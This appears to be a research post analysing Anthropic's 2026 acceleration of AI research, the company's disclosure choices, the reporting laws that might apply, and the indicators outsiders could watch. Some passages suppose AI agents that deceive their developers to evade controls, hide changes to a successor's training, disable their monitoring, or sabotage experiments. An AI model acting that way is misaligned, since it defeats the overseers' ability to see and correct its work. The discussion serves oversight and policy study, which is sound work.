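Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, answered METR's report. He gave two reasons for not revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up. The information was commercially sensitive, and publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he argued that this would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called the decision a tradeoff, thought the company had made the right call, and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

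His second reason is somewhat persuasive. Suppose publishing the details let one competitor double its pace six months sooner than it otherwise would. In those six months, it would make as much progress as in a year at its old pace. For anyone worried that AI is advancing faster than people can make it safe, that is a real drawback, and it grows with the number of competitors who can use the details.

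But the argument applies much better to methods than to measurements. A training recipe helps competitors directly, whereas they would learn little about what to do from a statement that progress is 1.97 times as fast, although it might persuade them to invest more in their own agents. The evidence METR most wanted to publish would probably help competitors more than such a statement but less than a training recipe.

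Both reasons lead to the same redactions, so the redactions can't show which mattered more. A better test would be whether the company shares the evidence with people who have no use for a roadmap. Anthropic passed this test with METR. Lawmakers would be another such audience, and a company worried only about competitors should have little objection to briefing them in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

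### A charitable and a critical reading

On the charitable reading, Anthropic disclosed more than it had to and became more candid as its evidence improved. It began arranging METR's assessment earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR received more access than it had expected. METR's criticism of the August report relied on figures from the private version, and Anthropic left those figures in although it had the right to redact them. The company then declared its threshold met based on forecasts, when it could have waited for stronger evidence from finished models.

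Anthropic also published unflattering figures. According to Mint, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Mowshowitz credits the company for allowing METR's investigation. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if they were necessary to get a report at all.

Brinsa writes that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic also wrote the threshold, measured itself against it and chose when to announce the result. It had revised the threshold shortly before the August report, which lists the change. Brinsa objects less to the acceleration than to how little of the evidence outsiders saw and how late they saw it. If a model is helping to build its successor, a delay in disclosure uses up the time in which anyone could have overseen the work.

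Critics can also point out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry on September 12 to improve AI more slowly, while his own company was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The appeal looks hypocritical to anyone who thinks Anthropic could have slowed down by itself, but it was also a kind of disclosure. Mowshowitz argues that people with inside information had been warning publicly for some time, and is surprised that so many outsiders waited for METR's figures before believing them. Warnings without evidence are easy to discount, particularly when they come from a company that sells the product.

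The record fits uncertainty and partial disclosure better than concealment. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations doubted that the company was past its threshold, which would be surprising if managers had known in July that it was. The criticism of the August wording is much harder to answer, because Anthropic could have told the public, as it had written in the private version, that it might already have exceeded a twofold speed-up, without revealing its methods.

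### Which motives would explain silence?

The most ordinary motive is to protect methods, as technology companies do all the time. This explains why a company would hide a new training technique or how it allocates its chips, but not why it would hide the overall pace of its work or the share that agents do. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on their use of agents in 2026 without revealing their techniques.

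The faster a company moves, the more reason it has to hide its pace if it wants to keep its lead. If it moves three times as fast as a competitor, its lead grows by two months of ordinary progress every month. An announcement might lead the competitor to copy its approach or governments to step in, so a fast company gains more from each month of silence than a slow one does. But a model that stays inside the company earns nothing directly, and customers may leave for competitors whose public models look better. A company could avoid much of this loss by selling a weaker model while its researchers use the best one.

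Companies have other reasons not to release a model, such as safety, the cost of running it, or a better model that is nearly ready, so keeping a model internal is not in itself evidence of this motive. The Indian Express notes that METR's list of unreleased models includes one from 2022, before Anthropic had coding agents that could have sped up its research.

Commitments that take effect at a threshold can give a company a reason not to notice that it has reached that threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic planned to have made its AI much harder to steal by the time the pace of its AI development had doubled, and to be monitoring everything that happens in that development. The company calls the second goal "eyes on everything". According to Zinner, it involves recording critical development work and using AI to look for insider threats from both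 people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans to test systematically whether its models are aligned, and to find more weaknesses in its safeguards through internal testing than outside participants find through its bug-bounty programmes.

These measures are expensive, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop. Its policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. This may have made it easier for the company to declare the threshold met. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, requires a halt, so OpenAI's managers would have a much stronger reason to argue that they had not reached it. A threshold with severe consequences protects people more if the company applies it honestly, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to apply it dishonestly.

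Investors could give a company reasons both to disclose such work and to hide it. Faster progress suggests future revenue, while a warning that humans might lose control suggests regulation and lawsuits. Anthropic's prospectus warns that as AI speeds up its own development, the company may lose sight of some processes, and people may find them hard to understand and control. Anthropic does not seem to have been trying mainly to excite investors, since it did not round its August estimate up to two, or mainly to reassure them, since it declared the threshold met during a share offering.

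The offering seems to have led to more disclosure, since Anthropic revised its account twice in fifteen days and announced the threshold in the prospectus. A private company with no plans to go public would not have had to write that document. Lawyers may also have preferred the prospectus to a blog post, because companies are usually careful about publicity around a share sale. Such caution can't explain everything, though, because McCandlish discussed METR's findings at length on social media on November 5.

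National security could justify silence if foreign governments might steal the methods, or if a government asked a company to keep its progress secret. It would be a reason to restrict technical details and inform officials first, which is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*, but it is a weaker reason to hide the pace from legislators. Anthropic did not need this explanation in 2026. It explained the redactions to METR by saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers, which would include foreign ones, and McCandlish did not mention a government request for secrecy.

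### Why companies speak anyway

Hiding a threefold speed-up can make it harder for a company to recruit researchers and raise money. Researchers like to work where progress is fastest and the tools are best, and a company can't easily advertise either without hinting at the cause. Investors are more likely to provide the large sums it needs for chips if they believe that AI is already improving AI. These motives encourage a company to disclose a speed-up, but also to exaggerate it, so a boast to recruits or investors is weaker evidence than an admission that exposes the company to new duties.

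Anthropic presents itself as careful, so its reputation would suffer more than most companies' if a former employee revealed that it had crossed a threshold and hidden it. In June it published what it called "previously unreported data" about its progress towards recursive self-improvement, and in September it promised regular figures so that the public and governments could follow the pace of that progress.

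A company that wants regulation or an industry-wide slowdown also needs others to believe that AI is accelerating. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with it. Companies that agree to slow down together must know how fast each is moving, so secrecy about the pace would undermine the policy Anthropic was asking for. Disclosing the pace conflicts with McCandlish's roadmap argument only if the measurements reveal methods. An outside evaluator could satisfy both aims by seeing the methods but publishing only the measurements, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he supported evaluators with access like an employee's.

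Staff can disclose a speed-up that their managers would prefer to keep secret. Suppose 200 people know that a company's pace has tripled, and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it within six months. If they act independently, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them will reveal it. With only 20 people, the chance is 18 percent. A company that wants secrecy therefore has to restrict who knows, but it can't get much of a speed-up from a model that only 20 people use. At Anthropic, staff compared their gains from internal models in Slack polls.

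Most employees know their own productivity better than the company's overall pace, so their departures are better evidence that something has changed than of how much it has changed. Confidentiality agreements and valuable shares also discourage people from speaking. If all employees face the same pressure, their decisions are not independent, and the chance of a leak is lower than an estimate that assumes independence would suggest.

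Field and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, out of public view. Almost all of the 25 favoured measures to increase transparency, but they were divided over whether regulators should set red lines.

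Anthropic's conduct in 2026 only partly matches this expectation. It kept its best models for its own staff for months, but it disclosed that the models existed and let METR publish their scores. The interviews were about who can use the systems, and a company can restrict access while being open about how fast it is progressing.

### What six months of silence would cost

At three times the earlier pace, six months of undisclosed work would produce as much progress as eighteen months did before. Outsiders who assumed the pace hadn't changed would expect only six months of progress, so their estimate would be a year behind.

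The table uses the example from Anthropic's policy, in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year at the old pace. It also shows what happens if the pace rises over the undisclosed period, which is more realistic than a sudden tripling.

| Pace during the six months | Earlier progress contained | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | 3-fold |
| Rises steadily from the old pace to three times | 12 months | 9-fold |
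| Twice for three months, then three times for three months | 15 months | 16-fold |
| Three times throughout | 18 months | 27-fold |

In the last row, an outsider who still assumed the old pace would underestimate the company's effective compute by a factor of nine. On a capability index that used to rise by 15 points a year, the company would have gained 22.5 points while outsiders expected 7.5.

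A reporting schedule that once worked can become too slow when development speeds up. If a company reports every six months and its pace triples, it would have to report every two months to keep the amount of unseen progress the same. The company might also need four months to confirm that anything had changed. Even if it then published within two months and deliberately hid nothing, the public could still be a year behind, measured in progress at the old pace.

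If Anthropic crossed its threshold by July 15, as METR thinks it may have, the company took almost four months to declare this, on November 10. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for what used to be nearly eight months of progress. Most of the delay may have come from real doubt, but that did not reduce how much the models improved in the meantime. Readers also waited 113 days after July 15 for METR's outside judgement on whether the models of that date had crossed the threshold, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models.

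Delaying disclosure does little harm if nobody would have acted on the information, but a great deal if evaluators would have tested the internal models, the company would have come under pressure to improve its security, or legislators would have had time to pass a law. These activities don't speed up just because AI research does. If research moves three times as fast, a three-month safety test takes as long as nine months of progress at the old pace. A company could let people start earlier by publishing its estimated pace, with the range of uncertainty, as soon as it has one, and its methods later.

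## What would a company have to report?

Suppose an AI developer in California has more than $500 million in annual revenue and an internal model that does most of the work on its successor. From January 1, 2027, the company develops AI three times as fast as before. Staff in New York and Illinois also use the model. The company has released nothing new and has had no accidents.

Neither the AI laws of those three states nor the European Union's AI Act would clearly require the company to report that its pace had tripled or that AI was doing the work. The company would have to send state officials a confidential summary of any assessment it had made of the risks from using the model internally. A company selling shares may have to tell investors more, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

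### Duties triggered by a release or an accident

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and they reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. The imagined company could therefore use its model internally for a year, and let METR test it, without publishing a report. When it released the successor, it would have to summarise its risk assessments, but not explain who built the model or how quickly.

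Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Most kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. One kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the company caught its internal model hiding changes to the successor's training, it might well have to report that, but fast progress by a model that follows instructions is not an incident.

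### Duties triggered by a risk assessment

Large developers in California must publish a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

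A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, though it would break the law if it had promised one in its own framework. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. Fast research matters under this definition only if it makes such an incident more likely, for instance because agents work too quickly for anyone to notice that one has escaped control.

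The company could write that it had assessed its internal model and considered the risk low because people approve every large training run. That might well be an adequate summary, even though it omits the pace of AI development. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for accelerated research, so an assessment under that policy would have to cover acceleration. A company without such a threshold could leave the subject out.

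California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. But they must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so they can't withdraw a promise quietly. They also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

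The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties, but a company needs the state's agreement to report on a different schedule. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter. The imagined company's summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by April 30. By then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

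All three states exempt these summaries from public-records requests. In California, late amendments removed the assessments from public disclosure, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). New York's office may pass summaries to other government bodies, so federal officials could learn of the acceleration. From 2028 the office must also produce an annual report, which may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of these models. The office could mention an acceleration there without naming the company.

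| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the imagined company would owe | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summary of any internal-use assessment, normally every three months | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same, within 30 days of each quarter's end | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027 | The same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Only a redacted audit report |
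| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Notice of a very large model; other duties disputed before release | Probably not |

### What would an auditor find?

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

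The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reporting, which do not cover the pace of research. If the framework promised a review before extensive internal use and the company skipped it, the auditor should find out. If the company carried out the review and tripled its pace anyway, the audit report could be entirely favourable. A company also might not receive its first report until the end of 2028, two years after the imagined acceleration began. By then it would have made as much progress as six years at its old pace would have produced.

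### The European exemption for research

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ training calculations. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act explicitly includes risks that come from developing a model.

However, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The imagined company would argue that this covers all its internal work. One of the Act's explanatory passages supports this argument, since it excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others. A regulator could reply that a model doing most of the work on the next commercial product is essential to providing it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat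 everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the exemption may not apply if the internal model shares its pre-training with a model already on sale.

Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to give the Commission a detailed safety report on each model, but the report isn't due until the model goes on the market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that this report goes to regulators, whereas California's transparency reports are public.

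### Can an employee report it?

Two hypothetical employees in California want to tell someone about the threefold speed-up in AI development. One monitors the company's agents for dangerous behaviour, and the other trains models and has worked out how fast they are improving.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The monitor qualifies and needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, without having to show that the company broke a law. A report that progress had tripled would probably not meet this test on its own. The monitor would have a much better chance by reporting that agents were changing the successor's training faster than anyone could check, and that some had disabled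 their monitoring.

Under SB 53, the monitor may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with power to act, but the law does not protect a disclosure to a journalist. The company may not use a confidentiality agreement to block a protected report. If the company dismisses the monitor, and the monitor shows that the report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

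SB 53's whistleblower protections probably don't cover employees who train models. The law preserves their right to report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but in this case there may be no violation to report. The people who know most about the pace of development may therefore have the least protection. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, according to the California Legislature. Illinois has similar rules, and New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

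California and Illinois also require large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with directors every quarter. Directors would then find it hard to claim they didn't know what employees had reported.

### Proposals for direct reporting

The rules proposed in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would come much closer to covering the imagined case. Developers would share measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would check those measurements periodically and also examine highly capable internal models. Both steps could happen without a release or an accident.

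Under the June plan, the public would learn less than CAISI would. Companies would publish how they track their progress, with redactions, rather than the results. In September OpenAI went further, writing that companies "should be required to publicly track" this progress. Three days later, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's case for mandatory federal rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

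OpenAI's plan would also reduce transparency in one respect, because it would replace state laws on the same risks. Those laws cover incidents with both internal and deployed models, whereas the plan's proposed incident reports cover only deployed ones. Lehane later supported requiring companies to notify other organisations if a model breaks into their systems during development. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plan's duties have to be carried out in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. For example, until CAISI has a reliable way to measure progress, companies would be reporting figures based on their own measures.

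Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated. Registered evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the most serious kinds to the Department of Commerce. An evaluator might notice a threefold speed-up, but would not have to report it unless it created such a risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but it has one advantage over them, which is that it would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The states' quarterly summaries would not apply to a company that kept all its models internal and sold nothing, because it would have no revenue.

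Several members of Congress have proposed reporting rules or bans. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. The bill would help here only if automating AI research counted as a dangerous capability. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause the training of advanced models until a new federal department had written safety rules, so the imagined company would have to stop its work rather than report it. The House and Senate versions were both in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

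None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a Republican president. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a special committee of both houses to address automated AI research. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own powers.

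New York might act sooner, because the RAISE Act allows the state's new AI office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could try to require a quarterly estimate of the pace of AI development without waiting for a new law.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

Companies can object that reports would expose trade secrets. The state laws already let developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A rule on the pace of research could allow redactions on the same terms.

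Security is harder to deal with. A foreign intelligence service could use even a bare figure of three to work out which company's models were most worth stealing. Each office that receives a detailed report also adds to the risk that someone will steal it, and the imagined company might have to send summaries to three states. Reporting to a single federal office would reduce that risk, but that office alone would then decide whether anyone else found out.

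Companies could also game the measure. The hypothetical company in the earlier comparison of baselines could truthfully report a speed-up anywhere from 1.9 to 4.5, and would probably choose the lowest figure if a speed-up of two triggered burdensome duties. A reporting rule would therefore have to fix the baseline, the period and the models to include, and someone outside the company would have to check the calculation. Regulators would also need to revise the measure as benchmarks saturate, which would give companies regular opportunities to lobby for an easier one.

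The cost of outside checks seems modest for companies of this size. Even at $1 million per person-year, four examinations a year, each as long as METR's at Anthropic, would cost about $2 million, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The company's staff would also have to spend time on them, and a small developer would find them much harder to afford.

Existing fines are also small. A company at the same threshold earns California's maximum fine of $1 million in less than 18 hours. If a few more months of secrecy were worth more than that, the fine alone would not be enough to make the company report.

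## What could outsiders notice?

If a company has no clear duty to report that its pace of AI development has tripled, outsiders may have to infer it. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. But even a secretive company buys chips, hires people and sells products. A faster pace would change how it does these things, as would many other causes. A sign is therefore useful only if it is much more likely when the pace has tripled than during ordinary growth.

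### Releases and withheld models

Suppose a company releases a model whenever it scores five points higher on a capability index than the last one. If progress tripled from 15 to 45 points a year, the time between releases would fall from four months to about 40 days. Under ordinary growth the gaps would stay roughly the same, though they could also shrink if the company tested its models for less time or released smaller improvements. In spring 2026, Todd asked whether an acceleration had begun, partly because Opus 4.6 had followed Opus 4.5 in less than three months and Mythos Preview had come two months later. Two short gaps can easily be luck. Three gaps of 40 days would be more convincing, but it would take four months to observe them.

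A company that kept its best models to itself would show a long gap between public releases, then an unusually large jump in capability. After nine months without a release, its next public model would be about 34 points better at the tripled pace, compared with 11 at the old pace. An exceptionally large training run or catching up with competitors can also cause a jump. Outsiders would see the jump only when the company released a model, after the hidden work was already done.

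Outsiders cannot easily count withheld models. Most researchers interviewed in 2025 for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* believed that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Secrecy was costly because a company's valuation depended on investors believing in its technical lead. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, said of the better models that companies might be hiding: "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Tom Davidson of Forethought believed this could change once internal AI drove most of the research. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models, though a company may also hold a model back because of safety testing or cost.

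A one-release lead also represents more hidden progress when development is faster. If releases are four months apart, the lead represents four months of progress at the old pace, but at triple the pace it represents what used to take a year. The difference in capability between the best internal and best public models is therefore more informative than the number of releases between them. Toner and colleagues list this gap among the easiest indicators to collect, but outsiders depend on the company or an evaluator to disclose it.

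### Chips, spending and staff

If AI agents were doing most of the research, a company would need a lot of compute to run them. An outsider might notice that its data-centre capacity had tripled in a year while its customers' use had only doubled. Under ordinary growth, the two would rise at closer rates. However, the company could be using the extra chips for one big training run, or it might have bought them for future customers. Outsiders would probably need several months of accounts and construction reports to see the difference.

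Spending should also shift from staff to compute, which is why Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80 percent. If it spends another $8 billion on running research agents, the share rises to 89 percent. A larger training run at the same price would raise it just as much, so outsiders would also need a breakdown of how the compute was used. If the company published the figure only once a year, outsiders could learn of the rise more than a year late.

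Anyone can follow the rental price of chips. According to Todd, it had historically fallen by about 30 percent a year, but it rose by 30 percent in the four months before his spring 2026 article. That is consistent with AI workers becoming more valuable. He estimates that one H100, a common AI chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent, could run around ten AI workers as capable as GPT-5. But customers' demand for coding agents would also raise the price, and outsiders can't tell from a market price which company has sped up.

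Revenue has a similar problem. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that increase came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and making up a growing share of the total. A company that withheld its best models might show no extra revenue.

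Hiring is probably the least reliable of these signs. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable until automation is complete, because each of them achieves more with AI. Headcount could therefore rise during a threefold speed-up, just as it does in ordinary growth. A change in the kind of staff would be more informative. If a company laid off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists, Toner and colleagues would take this as a sign that it expected to automate engineering soon, though a funding shortage or a change of strategy could produce the same pattern. Toner and colleagues also warn that agents might sideline employees well before the company changed whom it hired or dismissed.

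### Security and warnings from staff

A company whose models do valuable research has more reason to protect them from thieves. Anthropic planned to have much tighter security by the time its pace had doubled, so outsiders might notice tighter security before the acceleration. But many companies that hadn't sped up would also tighten security, because better models are worth stealing however fast they were developed, and AI agents were involved in several serious hacking incidents in 2026. Outsiders would also see only partial evidence of the change, such as job advertisements and published security standards.

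Departures are similarly ambiguous, because people leave AI companies for money, over disagreements or to join a competitor. Stephen McAleer, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the automation of AI research was steadily improving and might become harder to track from outside. He soon left for Anthropic, but that is very weak evidence of a secret at OpenAI. A group of departures from the team that trains models would be more informative, especially if those leaving independently gave the same reason.

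Public warnings by current staff are better evidence, because these people see the work and risk something by speaking. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They believed that companies were close to fully automating AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the letter's argument and found that the evidence supported rapid progress towards automation, but that the effect on the pace of AI was much less clear. The letter gave no specific justification. It's good evidence of what many insiders expected, but many would probably have signed whether their company's pace had risen by half or tripled.

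### Who could collect better measures?

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposed 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research. Toner and colleagues had published their own list in January. The table sorts both lists by who could best collect the information, though some entries fit more than one row.

| Who | Chan and colleagues | Toner and colleagues |
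|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Scores on AI research benchmarks; rough counts of researchers | Success at long or messy tasks and at learning on the job; benchmarks for engineering and running experiments; hiring patterns |
| An examiner with access | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; tests for misaligned behaviour; rehearsed sabotage; gains in compute efficiency; staff surveys | Benchmarks for ideas and strategy; the pace at which training methods improve; researchers' impressions |
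| The company | Researchers' use of time; AI's role in major decisions; defects in AI work; attempts by AI to subvert research; the split of compute; capital share; lists of what AI may do without approval | The split of research spending; the size of tasks given to AI; new kinds of work for people; the gap between internal and public models |

The company holds most of the best information. It could use software to classify what is on researchers' screens and record how much time they spend writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and checking results. Chan and colleagues would consider it strong evidence of automation if people moved from doing the work to directing and reviewing it. The software would miss ideas that people had away from their desks, and employees might reasonably object to being monitored.

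Several of the measures concern oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the research and having informed control over it. Suppose agents used to produce 300 changes a week and people reviewed all of them. If the agents now produce 900 and people still review 300, two-thirds of the changes go unreviewed. That may be acceptable if agents make fewer mistakes or if automated reviewers are good. To find out, the company could randomly sample AI work and compare the number of defects in work that people had reviewed closely with the number in work they hadn't. It could also tell agents to sabotage experiments in a test environment and measure how often its monitoring caught them. Automation can also make oversight easier, because agents leave far more detailed records than people do.

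Even a complete set of these measures could misrepresent the pace of AI development. If a company automated nearly everything except the choice of research direction, the measures would show a great deal of automation, but progress might still be slow because people were the bottleneck. If AI then took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the measures barely changed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that many of their measures record automation only after it has happened. Companies might also understate their automation to avoid government intervention, so outside organisations would need to check some of the figures.

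More data wouldn't necessarily end the argument between experts either, because both sides could explain nearly any new result. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress saw each remaining weakness of AI as something companies would soon fix, while those who expected a plateau thought that AI had taken over the easy tasks first and that the remaining ones were different in kind.

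### Combining three signs

Bayes' rule combines weak signs into one probability. It starts from a prior, the probability before any of the signs appeared. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports median forecasts of 8 and 20 percent for a tripling in some two-year period before 2029. A lower figure seems reasonable for a single company at a given time, so this example starts at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19.

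Each sign then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the sign if the pace has tripled, divided by the chance of seeing it under ordinary growth. The chances here are invented.

| Sign | Chance if the pace has tripled | Chance under ordinary growth | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a tripling so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between releases halve | 60% | 30% | 2 | 10% |
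| One release brings an unusually large jump | 60% | 20% | 3 | 24% |
| The company keeps far more compute for itself | 80% | 20% | 4 | 56% |

Together, the signs multiply the odds by 24 (2 × 3 × 4), which brings them to 24 to 19. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 companies have tripled their pace. About 14 of those 50 would show all three signs, and so would about 11 of the other 950. A company with all three signs is therefore slightly more likely than not to have tripled its pace.

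This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that under either explanation, one sign doesn't make another more likely. But they could easily share a cause. A huge delivery of chips would let a company train a much larger model, release models more often and keep more compute for its own use. Suppose one company in ten has just received such a delivery, whatever its pace of development, and that the delivery produces all three signs. Suppose also that each sign on its own is still as common as in the table.

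Of the 950 ordinary companies, 95 now show all three signs because of the chips, and about two more by coincidence. Of the 50 whose pace has tripled, about 16 show all three. A company that shows all three signs therefore has about a 16 in 113 chance, or 14 percent, of having tripled its pace. Treating the signs as independent would give 56 percent, which is four times as high.

The best next step would be to find out whether the company received a huge delivery of chips. If purchase records ruled that out, only about 11 of the companies with a tripled pace and two of the ordinary ones would still fit the evidence, and the probability of a tripled pace would rise to roughly 80 percent. Ruling out a rival explanation can help much more than finding another sign that the rival would also explain. Other causes, such as a new training method that people invented, could still produce several of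 the signs at once.

An investigator who watches five companies for two years, in six-month periods, has 20 opportunities to see a large jump. With a 20 percent chance of a jump each time, about four would be expected even if no company had tripled its pace, so it would be wrong to single out the most striking one and ignore the others. If a company was hiding its best models, the gaps between its releases might be no more likely to halve than under ordinary growth. The first sign would then have a likelihood ratio of one or less, and its absence would not be evidence against a speed-up.

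### What records of compute use could establish

An inspector could test the explanation about chips directly by using a company's records of compute use to work out how much computation it had available. If a cluster has 100,000 chips and each performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the cluster can perform about 10²⁶ calculations in 30 days. The inspector could conclude that the company had not trained a model that needed much more computation than this in that month, provided the records were complete and the company had no chips elsewhere.

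Records may also show what kind of work is being done. Chan and colleagues note that pre-training should be easy to identify because companies plan it months ahead and reserve hardware for it. For other work, they suggest labelling each job sent to a cluster and using another program to sort the logs of internal agents. If the share of compute used to run internal agents rose much faster than the share used to serve customers, that would suggest automation rather than ordinary business growth.

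Some categories would still be hard to separate. Reinforcement learning and an agent doing research can look very similar from the amount of compute alone, because both involve a model attempting tasks. Companies may also classify the same work differently, and a more efficient method can reduce the compute an activity uses without reducing how much of it is done. Even imperfect records could help settle whether Tadepalli is right that extra compute for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

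Compute records can't show whether a person or an AI agent designed an experiment, because the experiment uses the same chips for the same time either way. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by people with that used for experiments designed mainly by AI, but someone at the company would have to label each experiment. The records also can't show how fast research progressed. Two research teams could each use a million chip-hours, and one might double the efficiency of training while the other found nothing. An inspector would need the experiments' results or the models' scores to tell the teams apart.

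In 2026 outsiders had little of this information. Chan and colleagues report that many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024, and that public estimates based on spending can't show in detail how companies use their chips. IFP proposes that CAISI work with the industry to develop verification technology, including a data centre whose use inspectors could fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor compute without the cooperation of a company or foreign government. Most of these tools would still have to be built.

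### False alarms and a missed speed-up

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a public sign that looked like a tripling. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated from Anthropic's chart that the company's best score had risen by about eight points in two months, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. But Mythos 5 improved on it at about the old pace. Someone who had announced a tripling in April would have been wrong about the size of the speed-up, though later models suggested that Anthropic had sped up.

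Todd avoided the mistake by asking whether AI help could have been a strong enough cause. Anthropic estimated that even the fourfold uplift its staff reported would make the overall pace less than twice as fast, so he thought a fluke, catching up or a large training run was a more plausible explanation.

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 could have caused a different kind of false alarm. Progress did accelerate, as Epoch AI later confirmed, but an observer would have been wrong to conclude that AI had begun to do the research.

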